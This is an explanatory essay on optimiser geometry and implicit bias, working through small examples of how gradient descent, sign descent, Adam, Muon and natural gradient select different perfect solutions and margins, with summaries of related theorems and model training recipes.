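# Optimiser geometry and learned behaviour: does the update rule change what a neural network learns, or only how fast?

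## What an optimiser's geometry is, and what a fixed loss leaves open

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the data. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment (token) that came next. The training program uses the loss to compute the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the weights.

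The simplest optimiser is gradient descent. It multiplies the gradient g by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights: w ← w − ηg. The version used in practice, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates g from a small random batch of examples at each step. Most large models use more elaborate optimisers. Adam, Shampoo and Muon start from the same gradient as SGD but move the weights in different directions, because they measure the size of a weight change differently.

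Suppose we train two copies of a network on the same data with the same loss, one with Adam and the other with Muon. They may end up behaving differently, or one may just reach the same behaviour sooner.

### Steepest descent needs a ruler

The negative gradient is the direction of steepest descent only if distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared changes). "Steepest" means the most descent per unit of distance, and weights have no natural measure of distance. Moving one weight by 1 and moving a hundred weights by 0.1 each are equally large changes by the Euclidean measure. If distance is instead the largest change in any single weight, the first change is ten times as large as the second.

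Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, treat the choice of ruler as the main difference between optimisers. They write ‖Δw‖ for the size of a weight change Δw under whatever measure (norm) one likes, and look for the change that minimises

g·Δw + (λ/2)‖Δw‖²

The term g·Δw is the change in the loss to first order, that is, as if the loss surface were flat and tilted. The other term is a charge for distance, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. To solve this, write Δw = −s·t, where t is a direction of length one and s says how far to go. The expression becomes −s(g·t) + λs²/2. Whatever s is, the best t is the length-one direction with the largest g·t. Call that largest value ‖g‖† (mathematicians know it as the dual norm of g). What remains is −s‖g‖† + λs²/2, which is lowest at s = ‖g‖†/λ. So the answer is

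Δw = −(‖g‖†/λ)·t

The direction t depends on the gradient g and the norm, while λ affects only the step's length. In practice, engineers replace the factor multiplying t with a tuned learning rate. An optimiser's geometry is the norm it uses. With the Euclidean norm, t points along g and the rule is SGD.

Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998, measures distance by what happens to the model's outputs. A model that gives probabilities has an output distribution, and a change of weights is large if it shifts that distribution a lot. For small changes the squared distance is ΔwᵀFΔw, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

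F = average of (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ

Here ∇ log p is the gradient of the log-probability of an output, and the average is over outputs sampled from the model's own distribution. For small Δw, ½ΔwᵀFΔw is approximately the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Setting the derivative of g·Δw + ½ΔwᵀFΔw to zero gives g + FΔw = 0, so the step is −F⁻¹g times a learning rate.

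For example, suppose the only weight is the probability p that a coin lands heads. Then F is 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 51 at p = 0.02. A shift of 0.01 in p therefore counts as more than three times as long at p = 0.02 as at p = 0.5. This seems right, since going from 2% to 3% raises the odds of heads by about half, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Natural gradient descent shortens its steps in p where F is larger.

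F⁻¹ is a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step and can change its direction as well as its length. Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro (2020), in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*, note that in the limit of very small steps, using a fixed preconditioner is equivalent to plain gradient descent on a stretched copy of the weight space. For a model with a billion weights, the Fisher matrix F has 10¹⁸ entries, so large-scale methods need a substitute that takes less memory and computation.

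Adam scales each weight's step separately. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by −η·m/√v. Without the averaging, m is the current gradient g and v is g², so m/√v is g/|g|, which is +1 or −1. Every weight then moves by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss, which is called sign descent. Bernstein and Newhouse use the known result that sign descent is steepest descent when the size of a change is measured by the largest movement of any single weight. If the only limit is that no weight may move by more than 1, the loss falls most, to first order, when every weight moves by 1 in the direction that lowers it.

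Real Adam differs slightly from this because it averages gradients across batches. When a weight's gradient keeps flipping sign from batch to batch, m stays near zero while √v does not, so the weight barely moves. The averaging damps noise, though Bernstein and Newhouse regard its precise role as an open problem. AdamW, the version in common use, also shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step, separately from the gradient.

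Adam treats the weights as one long list, but most of a network's weights are in matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. Any matrix G splits into independent channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. This gives G = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are the output directions, the columns of V are the input directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values. The largest singular value, or spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the length of an input vector.

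Shampoo uses this structure. For each weight matrix it accumulates two smaller matrices, L from GGᵀ (how the rows of the gradient correlate) and R from GᵀG (how the columns do), and steps along L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). With the accumulation switched off, L^(−1/4) is UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and R^(−1/4) is VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. The powers of Σ then cancel in the product, leaving UVᵀ, which has the same channels as G, all with strength one. Bernstein and Newhouse prove that this is steepest descent when the size of a change is measured by the largest spectral norm among the changes to the network's matrices. They also give a reason for using this norm. In a linear model with squared loss, the loss after a weight change is at most the first-order estimate plus a term proportional to the squared spectral norm of the change, and the UVᵀ step minimises this upper bound. This result motivates using the norm in deep networks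 but does not prove that the same bound holds there.

Muon keeps a running sum of past gradients, M (the momentum), and directly replaces it with UVᵀ, the matrix with the same channels and all non-zero singular values equal to one. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out that Shampoo without averaging is the Muon update. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study Spectral GD, a simpler version that is easier to prove theorems about because it drops the momentum and orthogonalises the gradient exactly.

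Computing U and V exactly at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates the result. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a full recipe. It scales the matrix down so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies a polynomial that maps each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A weak channel with a singular value of 0.10 rises to 0.34 after one pass and 0.99 after two. A strong channel near 1 moves to about 0.70 and then 1.11. After eight such passes, two more with gentler coefficients bring the values close to 1.

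### One gradient through three rules

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the gradient G with rows (3, 4) and (0.4, −0.3). The rows are at right angles, since 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0. Each row is therefore a separate channel, and the singular values are the row lengths, 5 and 0.5.

SGD steps against G, so the second row of weights moves a tenth as far as the first. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry, so it steps against the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both rows of weights then move equally far, but each step is turned about 8 degrees from the matching row of G. Muon (again with a single gradient and no momentum) steps against the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both rows move equally far, and each step stays aligned with its row of G.

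Each of these steps is the steepest under its own measure of length. The table gives the first-order drop in the loss for a step of length one under each of three measures.

| Rule | Euclidean length 1 | Largest entry 1 | Largest singular value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.02 | 6.31 | 5.05 |
| Sign descent | 3.85 | 7.70 | 5.44 |
| Muon | 3.89 | 6.88 | 5.50 |

In each column, the update rule designed for that measure of step size does best, though often by a small margin. The rules differ much more in where the drop in loss comes from. The weak row accounts for 1% of the drop under SGD and 9% under each of the other two rules.

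Sign descent and Muon do much the same thing here only because the rows are at right angles. If the second row were (0.3, 0.4) instead, it would be a faint copy of the first. Sign descent would still give both rows the same push, (1, 1), because Adam-like rules raise weak entries. Muon raises weak channels, and this gradient has only one channel, so there is nothing to equalise. Its update would have rows of roughly (0.60, 0.80) and (0.06, 0.08), leaving the second row a tenth the size of the first, exactly as SGD would.

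Raising the weak row may or may not be a good idea, because the row could contain either a rare but real pattern, which SGD would be slow to learn, or the noise of one batch.

### One minimum or many

Optimisers that take different steps can still produce the same network. If the loss surface is a bowl with one lowest point, every optimiser that converges to that point produces the same weights, and therefore a network that behaves the same way in every situation. In that case, the choice of optimiser affects only how quickly training converges.

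Networks are rarely like this, because they usually have more weights than the data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, use an example small enough to check by hand. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Gradient descent and sign descent both start from (0, 0). The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent moves in that direction and stops at (0.2, 0.4). Sign descent with small steps moves both weights equally and stops at (⅓, ⅓). Both models fit the training example exactly, but given the new input (1, 0), the model from gradient descent predicts 0.2 and the other predicts ⅓.

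Neither the loss nor the data determines whether training reaches 0.2 or 0.33. Researchers call a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its implicit bias.

Having many minima is necessary for this kind of difference but doesn't guarantee it. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Two optimisers could therefore reach different minima that give the same function, or functions too similar for any test to tell apart.

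### Three meanings of a fixed loss

Much disagreement about optimisers comes from the phrase "the same loss", which people use for at least three situations.

A fixed loss can mean that two runs use the same loss function, with the same formula and the same data. This is a weak condition because, if both runs stop after the same number of steps, the faster one will usually have reduced the loss further, and that alone may explain any difference in behaviour.

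A fixed loss can mean that both runs end at the same value, which is the comparison at matched loss. This roughly corrects for the head start of a faster optimiser, but a loss is an average, so models with the same loss can make different predictions. For example, on a corpus that is half prose and half code, one model could give the correct next token a probability of 0.5 throughout, while another gives it 1.0 on the code and 0.25 on the prose. Both would have a loss of 0.69. Even if the loss surface is a bowl with a single minimum, two runs that stop partway down at the same height can be on opposite sides. It also matters whether the losses match on the training data or on held-out (validation) data, since models with equal training loss can differ in how well they generalise.

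In the strictest meaning, both runs reach the lowest possible loss, as in the example with the line, and one asks which of the perfect solutions each run finds. The models then agree on every training example and can differ only on other inputs. Mathematicians like this setting because it leaves out speed. Language models do not train in it, since text is never fully predictable and pretraining stops long before a model fits its corpus perfectly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives the training loss of its largest model as 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps of pretraining. A theorem about perfect solutions may still describe the direction in which such a model was moving, but that needs a separate argument.

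### Five things that might differ

"Different behaviour" is no clearer a phrase, and a finding about one kind of difference does not automatically carry over to another.

Speed is how many steps, tokens or hours a run needs to reach a given loss. Everyone agrees that optimisers differ here.

A network's internal representation is how its hidden layers encode its inputs. One measurable property of it is the number of independent directions the hidden activity uses. Researchers can measure large differences in representation between networks with identical outputs. For example, doubling a hidden layer's activity and halving its outgoing weights changes the representation but not the output.

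Predictions on new inputs are the first level at which a user could notice a difference between two models. The models can agree on inputs that resemble the training data and disagree badly on inputs that break a pattern that held throughout training.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, usually as probabilities given the situation. Changes in prediction and changes in policy do not always correspond closely. Suppose one model puts 60% on an action and another puts 90% on it. They act alike if both always take the most likely action, but choose differently fairly often if both sample. Because each action changes what the agent faces next, a small difference can lead two agents into quite different situations ten steps later.

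Goal-like behaviour is a pattern across many situations that an observer can best summarise by naming an outcome the agent brings about. Goal misgeneralisation belongs at this level. It occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training rewards but was not the intended one. Evidence of a difference in goal-like behaviour has to come from situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. A change in a few predictions, or in the rank of a weight matrix, does not provide that evidence.

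### Two views, and what developers use

On one view, a large enough network has many good minima of about equal quality, the data and architecture determine what it learns, and an optimiser should be judged by how quickly and reliably it lowers the loss. By contrast, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser also helps determine which solution the network reaches. Dragutinović and colleagues add that the mechanism that speeds up training can itself change what the network learns.

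The two views disagree most clearly about models trained to the same loss. If the vehicle view is right and the optimiser changes only how fast a network learns, two models trained with different optimisers to the same loss should differ only about as much as two runs of one optimiser with different random seeds. That is a demanding baseline, and a fair test also has to tune each optimiser properly, because the learning rate and batch size can change the solution too.

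Practice is changing, but Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA still describe Adam-style optimisers as the most common in language-model pretraining. NVIDIA used AdamW to train *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which has 120 billion parameters (weights), on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the same recipe with a few adjustments, mainly to the learning-rate schedule. *K2-Horizon* lists AdamW for the mid-training of all its models, which have up to 375 billion parameters.

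Several of the largest open models have moved to Muon. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens with MuonClip, a variant with an added guard against instability. (Kimi K2 is unrelated to K2-Horizon.) DeepSeek later used Muon for *DeepSeek-V4*, whose larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which uses "Per-Head Muon".

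The stated reasons concern the efficiency and stability of training. DeepSeek cites faster convergence and better stability, and Moonshot cites token efficiency, meaning more progress per token of data. In the NVIDIA experiments, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, both beat AdamW. They also maintained model quality at batch sizes of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse.

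"Trained with Muon" is also a loose description. DeepSeek-V4 keeps AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the final prediction layer and the normalisation weights. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), splits the query weights of the attention layers by head, the units that each look up earlier text in their own way. It orthogonalises each head's update separately, so that one head's large gradients no longer affect how Muon rescales another's. For the embeddings and the prediction layer it uses a third rule, which evens out the typical size of the update across rows and columns and needs less memory than Adam. It keeps AdamW for the normalisation weights and other small parameters. Such a model therefore trains under at least three geometries at once, and a comparison of "Muon" with "Adam" at this scale is a comparison of how each updates the large weight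 matrices between the embeddings and the prediction layer.

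## Theorems on which perfect solution each geometry selects

For a linear model with more weights than training examples, a short calculation often shows which of the many perfect solutions an update rule reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues did these calculations for gradient descent, mirror descent, natural gradient and general steepest descent. The answers depend heavily on the loss function, and all require conditions that real networks only partly meet.

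### Squared loss and the nearest solution

For a linear model that predicts w·x with squared loss (w·x − y)², the gradient on one example is 2(w·x − y)x, a multiple of the input x. With several examples, it is a weighted sum of their inputs. Gradient descent therefore stays on the flat surface formed by adding every weighted sum of training inputs (the span of the data) to the starting point. The zero-loss solutions form another flat surface. Moving along it changes no training prediction, so it is at right angles to the first. The two surfaces meet at one point, the zero-loss solution nearest to the start in Euclidean distance. Gradient descent reaches this point whatever the step size or batch size, as long as training converges. Momentum does not change this if the weights start at zero.

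In the earlier example, with the single training input (1, 2), target 1 and a zero start, this is the solution (0.2, 0.4).

Mirror descent extends the argument to other measures of distance. Its user picks a strictly bowl-shaped function ψ of the weights, the potential, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of to w:

∇ψ(w_new) = ∇ψ(w) − η∇L(w)

If ψ is half the squared length of w, then ∇ψ(w) = w and the rule is gradient descent. For any other potential, the quantity that moves within the span of the data is ∇ψ(w). The matching notion of distance is the Bregman divergence,

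D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀)

which is the height of ψ at w above the tangent plane that touches ψ at w₀. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if mirror descent reaches zero loss, it does so at the zero-loss solution with the least Bregman divergence from the start. At that solution the gradient of D, which is ∇ψ(w) − ∇ψ(w₀), has to be a weighted sum of training inputs, since otherwise a small move along the zero-loss surface would lower D. Mirror descent produces exactly this kind of difference.

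For example, let ψ = ½(w₁² + 4w₂²), so that the metric (the matrix that defines squared distance) is diag(1, 4). With a zero start, ∇ψ = (w₁, 4w₂) = c(1, 2) for some number c, so w = (c, c/2). The condition w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 then gives c = ½ and the solution (0.5, 0.25). This metric gives movement in w₂ more weight, so the solution relies more on w₁ than gradient descent's does. Both models fit the training example exactly, but for the new input (1, −1) gradient descent's model predicts −0.2 and the other predicts +0.25. If the sign of the output decided the class, the two models would put this input in opposite classes.

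Another common potential is the entropy, ψ = Σ(w log w − w), for positive weights. Its gradient is ∇ψ = log w, so each step multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. Starting from (s, s), the weights end at (su, su²), where u is the positive solution of su + 2su² = 1.

| Potential | Start | Zero-loss solution | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½(w₁² + w₂²) | (0, 0) | (0.20, 0.40) | −0.20 |
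| ½(w₁² + 4w₂²) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.25) | +0.25 |
| Entropy | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.25) | +0.25 |
| Entropy | (0.01, 0.01) | (0.07, 0.47) | −0.40 |
| Entropy | (0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.01, 0.50) | −0.49 |

Two of the rows agree by coincidence. The three entropy rows have the same data, loss and update rule, and differ only in their starting weights. When those weights are very small, almost all the weight ends up on w₂, close to the sparse solution (0, 0.5).

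The first step of this argument fails for a neural network. The network's gradient is a weighted sum of the derivatives of its outputs with respect to the weights, and those derivatives change as the weights change, so the updates need not stay in one fixed span. The argument also applies only when the loss has no explicit penalty on the weights, because adding even a small multiple of the squared length of w would leave the linear model with a single minimum.

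### Large steps, and norms without a rule

Gunasekar and colleagues use "natural gradient" broadly, for any rule that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a metric H(w), which may vary with w. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of a potential, natural gradient follows the same path as mirror descent as the step size goes to zero, and so reaches the solution with the least Bregman divergence.

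With larger steps, training can end at a different solution. For the entropy potential, the inverse metric multiplies each gradient component by the corresponding weight. At the start (1, 1), the model predicts 3 where the target is 1, so the gradient is 2 × 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 8). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.2), where the loss is zero and training stops. Tiny steps would have led to (0.5, 0.25). The learning rate therefore affects which perfect solution training reaches, which cannot happen with gradient descent on this problem. Real training always takes finite steps, often large ones.

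Steepest descent under a norm of the form √(wᵀDw), such as the one with D = diag(1, 4), reaches the solution nearest to the start in that norm. The step is a linear function of the gradient, so the total movement depends only on the sum of all the gradients. Steepest descent under other norms may not reach the nearest solution, because sign descent and most other rules apply a nonlinear function to each gradient before adding, which makes the total movement depend on the whole path.

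Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with three weights and two training examples: input (1, 1, 1) with target 1, and input (1, 2, 0) with target 10. They ran steepest descent under the ℓ4/3 norm (the sum of the absolute values each raised to the power 4/3, all raised to the power 3/4). The end point changed with the step size, and even in the limit of tiny steps it was not the nearest solution in that norm. In the example with one input, sign descent does reach the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, (⅓, ⅓), but only because the signs of the gradient stay fixed when there is a single training example.

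In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) still treat the Euclidean case as the only one in the ℓp family with such a rule for squared loss. So nobody can use the norm and starting point alone to predict which solution sign descent will reach, even for a linear model.

### When the Fisher matrix makes no difference

The usual form of natural gradient descent uses the Fisher information matrix as its metric. For a linear model whose errors are Gaussian with variance 1, the gradient of the log-probability of an output y with respect to the weights w is (y − w·x)x. The outer product of this gradient with itself, averaged over outputs drawn from the model, is xxᵀ, so the Fisher matrix is the average of xxᵀ over inputs. The result of training depends on which inputs are included in that average.

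Suppose they are the training inputs. Write X for the matrix whose rows are these inputs, so that the Fisher matrix is XᵀX up to a constant factor. With fewer examples than weights this matrix has no inverse, and the usual remedy is damping, which means adding a small multiple λ of the identity matrix I before inverting. The gradient is Xᵀr, where r is the list of prediction errors (up to a constant), and the damped step is along (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀr. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

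(XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)

and therefore (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The step is again Xᵀ times a list of numbers, which is a weighted sum of training inputs. It never leaves the span of the data, so from the same start it reaches the same zero-loss solution as gradient descent. The same holds for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where it is not zero.

For the single input (1, 2), XᵀX has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). With λ = 1, the damped inverse is one sixth of the matrix with rows (5, −2) and (−2, 2). Multiplying the gradient direction (1, 2) by this inverse gives (1, 2)/6, so the preconditioner changes the length of the step but not its direction.

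Now suppose the average runs over the whole population of inputs that the model might meet, and that in this population the two features are uncorrelated with mean squares 1 and 4. The Fisher matrix is then diag(1, 4). Its inverse turns (1, 2) into (1, 0.5), which is outside the span, and training ends at (0.5, 0.25). Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, give the end point from a zero start for any fixed positive-definite preconditioner P:

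w = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y

This formula yields (0.2, 0.4) when P is the identity, which is gradient descent, and (0.5, 0.25) when P = diag(1, ¼), which is natural gradient. The population version of natural gradient selects the perfect fit with the smallest mean squared output over the population. In the example, that quantity is w₁² + 4w₂², which is 0.5 for natural gradient's solution and 0.68 for gradient descent's.

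The exception for the training sample holds only with the full matrix. If an engineer saves memory by keeping only the diagonal of XᵀX, which is diag(1, 4) in the example, the step leaves the span and training again ends at (0.5, 0.25). Adam also keeps one number per weight but divides by its square root, which replaces diag(1, 4) with diag(1, 2). The direction is then (1, 1) and the solution is (⅓, ⅓), as for sign descent. Approximating a preconditioner to save memory can therefore also determine which solution training reaches.

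### Noisy labels

A difference between perfect solutions matters in practice if one predicts better on new data. Amari and colleagues computed the expected error exactly for linear regression in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of weights d both grow, with d/n approaching a constant γ greater than 1. The error has two parts: the variance, which comes from random noise in the training labels, and the bias, which would remain without that noise.

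If the noise has variance σ², the variance part is at least σ²/(γ − 1), and natural gradient with the population Fisher matrix attains this minimum. With twice as many weights as examples (γ = 2), the minimum is σ². Every zero-loss solution must fit the noise, but this natural gradient solution fits it with the function whose output is smallest on average over new inputs, so the noise adds the least error to predictions on those inputs. Natural gradient with the training-sample Fisher matrix lacks this advantage because it reaches the same solution as gradient descent.

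The bias depends on the true weights. Gradient descent has the lower bias when these are about equally large in all directions, and natural gradient does when they are concentrated in the directions where the inputs vary least. The preconditioner with the lowest possible bias matches the covariance of the true weights, which nobody knows before training. A target too complicated for the model to represent acts much like extra label noise, so it tends to favour natural gradient.

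*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, a set of lecture notes by Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), explains that every learning rule does hardly better than guessing on some distribution of data. An optimiser's bias can therefore help only if it suits the data.

Amari and colleagues then tested their predictions on small neural networks. They trained a "teacher" network on half of the training images in a standard dataset, then trained a "student" with one hidden layer to reproduce the teacher's outputs on images from the other half. In the noise experiment, the student had 80 hidden units and 1,024 training examples, and they added random noise to the teacher's outputs. They estimated the population Fisher matrix from up to 100,000 unlabelled images and trained until the error was below 0.2% of its starting value. As they raised the noise, both methods did worse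 on test data, but gradient descent deteriorated faster. When they estimated the matrix from fewer images, which makes it more like the training-sample version, the results moved toward those of gradient descent.

These experiments suggest that the distinction between the two Fisher matrices also holds outside linear models, at least in small networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. The theory covers only preconditioners that stay fixed during training or keep the step within the span of the data, so it excludes Adam. Stopping early, as language-model pretraining always does, also changes the comparison. The variance part grows throughout training, so gradient descent can have the lower error if both runs stop early, even where natural gradient would eventually do better.

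### Logistic loss and the largest margin

Classifiers and language models train on losses that never reach zero. With labels y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which keeps falling as the score y w·x rises. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction can still converge, and it determines how the model classifies every input.

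For this kind of loss, steepest descent under any norm approaches the largest possible margin in that norm, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size. The margin of a classifier is its lowest score on any training example, once the weights have been scaled to length one in the chosen norm. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this convergence for the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), which behaves like the logistic loss when the scores are large.

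In the two-weight example, with input (1, 2) and label +1, the score is w₁ + 2w₂. Among weights of Euclidean length one, the direction (1, 2) gives the highest score, so gradient descent ends in that direction. Sign descent uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight. When that size is limited to 1, (1, 1) gives the highest score, so sign descent ends in that direction. The new input (3, −2) scores 3 − 4 = −1 along gradient descent's direction and 3 − 2 = +1 along sign descent's, so the two classifiers assign it opposite labels.

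The weights grow without limit, so any finite starting point eventually becomes negligible and does not affect their final direction. This can take so long that an actual run stops far from the exact limit the theorem gives. Suppose gradient descent starts at distance one from the origin, at right angles to (1, 2), and takes tiny steps on the exponential loss. The component at right angles never changes, while the component along (1, 2) grows only as the logarithm of time, measured as step size multiplied by number of steps. When this time reaches a million, the weights still point 8 degrees away from their final direction. A run a million times as long would reduce the angle to 4 degrees.

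It also does not cover methods whose preconditioner depends on past gradients. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that this sum stays finite under the exponential loss. The large gradients from early in training therefore permanently affect the preconditioner, and the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

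### Margins in deep networks

The margin results extend to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L, usually the number of layers. ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), qualify if they have no bias terms and no skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it). Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, have skip connections and so do not qualify.

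Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, studied steepest descent under any norm on such networks, with infinitesimal steps. They proved that once the network classifies all its training data correctly and the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin in that norm never falls. They also proved that any direction the weights settle into meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. These are first-order conditions, like a zero slope at the top of a hill, and points that meet them need not be even locally optimal. The theorem therefore identifies the final margin exactly for a linear model but only narrows down the candidates for a deep network.

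Practical optimisers add momentum, and Adam also divides by a running average. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) covers both features. It proves that Muon tends toward the largest margin when weight size is measured by the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, and that Adam, like sign descent, tends toward the largest ℓ∞ margin. ("Tends toward" again refers to KKT points.) When Muon updates the matrices and Adam updates the remaining weights, as is common, the norm combines the two measures, and the ratio of the two learning rates determines how much each contributes.

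Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 images, until the training loss reached 10⁻⁸. On average over ten random seeds, normalised gradient descent produced the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum produced the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon produced the largest spectral margin. Networks with the same, nearly perfect training loss therefore differed in ways that match each optimiser's geometry. The experiment compared margins, which alone do not show how often the networks disagreed on new images.

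The theorems assume that the network is smooth, that its weights converge in direction, and that the learning rate decays faster than t^(1/L − 1), where t is training time. For two layers (L = 2), this means faster than 1/√t. ReLU networks are not smooth, so they need a further condition. The ReLU networks in the experiment appeared to violate it, but their margins followed the same pattern.

The condition on the learning rate matters a great deal for Adam. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) showed that with a constant or slowly decaying rate, Adam behaves differently from sign descent late in training. Each step multiplies Adam's running average of squared gradients by at least β₂ (commonly 0.999), which limits how fast the average can shrink. If the squared gradients shrink faster than this, the average soon consists almost entirely of old, large gradients. The average's relative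 values across the weights then stop changing, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a fixed preconditioner set early in training.

The final margin is then a weighted Euclidean margin whose weights depend on the run's history. For a learning rate proportional to t^α, this happens whenever α is above 1/L − ½, which includes a constant rate in any network with more than two layers. Gronich and Vardi proved that, in deep linear networks, no single norm describes the direction Adam converges to under such schedules. For a network with one unit per layer, they could make Adam converge to a wide range of directions by changing only the network's initial weights.

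They checked this on three-layer ReLU networks, for which the limit on α is about −0.17. The fastest-decaying schedule, t^(−0.7), gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, and t^(−0.1) and a constant rate gave the smallest. Adam adds a small constant ε to its denominator to avoid division by zero. In very long runs, the gradients become smaller than ε, and Adam behaves more like ordinary gradient descent. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the differences between schedules were still visible at the end of training.

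A proof about sign descent therefore does not necessarily hold for Adam, although researchers often use one as a stand-in for the other. Two runs of Adam with different schedules can have different biases, so an experiment that varies the optimiser also has to control the schedule. Both sets of results describe training at losses far below those reached in language-model pretraining, down to 10⁻²⁰ in these experiments.

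Most developers also use weight decay, which prevents the unbounded weight growth that the margin theorems rely on. For AdamW, Gronich and Vardi cite a theorem by Xie and Li (2024) that the points where training settles meet the KKT conditions for minimising the loss among weights whose largest absolute entry stays under a cap. The ℓ∞ norm appears again, now as a limit on the weights.

### Natural gradient and the way a model is written

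A linear model with coefficients β can train β directly, or it can train two lists of weights, u and v, and set each coefficient to β = uv, which makes it a two-layer diagonal network. Both versions can represent the same functions, but gradient descent can lead to different solutions. For a given coefficient β, u² + v² is smallest when u and v are equal in size, and it then equals 2|β|. A small Euclidean length for u and v therefore means a small sum of absolute coefficients, which is the ℓ1 norm of β. Under the logistic loss, gradient descent on u and v tends toward the largest margin in this norm, which favours sparse solutions. With L layers, where L is more than two, the exponent on |β| falls from 1 to 2/L and the preference for sparsity is stronger.

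Natural gradient measures distance between output distributions, so its path should not depend on how the model is parametrised. *Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) states that, with infinitesimal steps, natural gradient follows the same path through function space under any two parametrisations, provided the map between their weights is smooth and neither this map nor the Fisher matrix loses rank along the way. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) points out that such assumptions often go unstated. Finite steps make the invariance only approximate, and damping weakens it further, because the added term λI measures Euclidean distance in the chosen weights.

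For the logistic loss, Kerekes and colleagues also worked out where natural gradient goes when the Fisher matrix comes from the training sample and the model has at least as many weights as examples. Let s be the score of one training example. The slope of the loss with respect to s is −1/(1 + eˢ), and the Fisher information about s is eˢ/(1 + eˢ)². Dividing one by the other gives the rate at which natural gradient raises the score:

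ds/dt = 1 + e⁻ˢ

This approaches 1 for every example. All the training scores eventually grow at the same rate, so the differences between them become negligible relative to their size. Gradient descent, by contrast, pushes up only the lowest scores and puts no upper limit on the others.

Two training examples are enough for the methods to learn different classifiers. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (4, 1), both with label +1. Gradient descent ends in the direction (1, 0), which scores them 1 and 4. Natural gradient makes the scores equal, so w₁ = 4w₁ + w₂, and it ends in the direction (1, −3), which scores both of them 1. On the new input (1, 1), gradient descent's classifier gives a score of +1 and natural gradient's gives −2. Both methods use only the training sample, and with squared loss they would have reached the same solution. They differ under logistic loss because it has no single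 end point within the span of the data, where many directions classify both training examples correctly.

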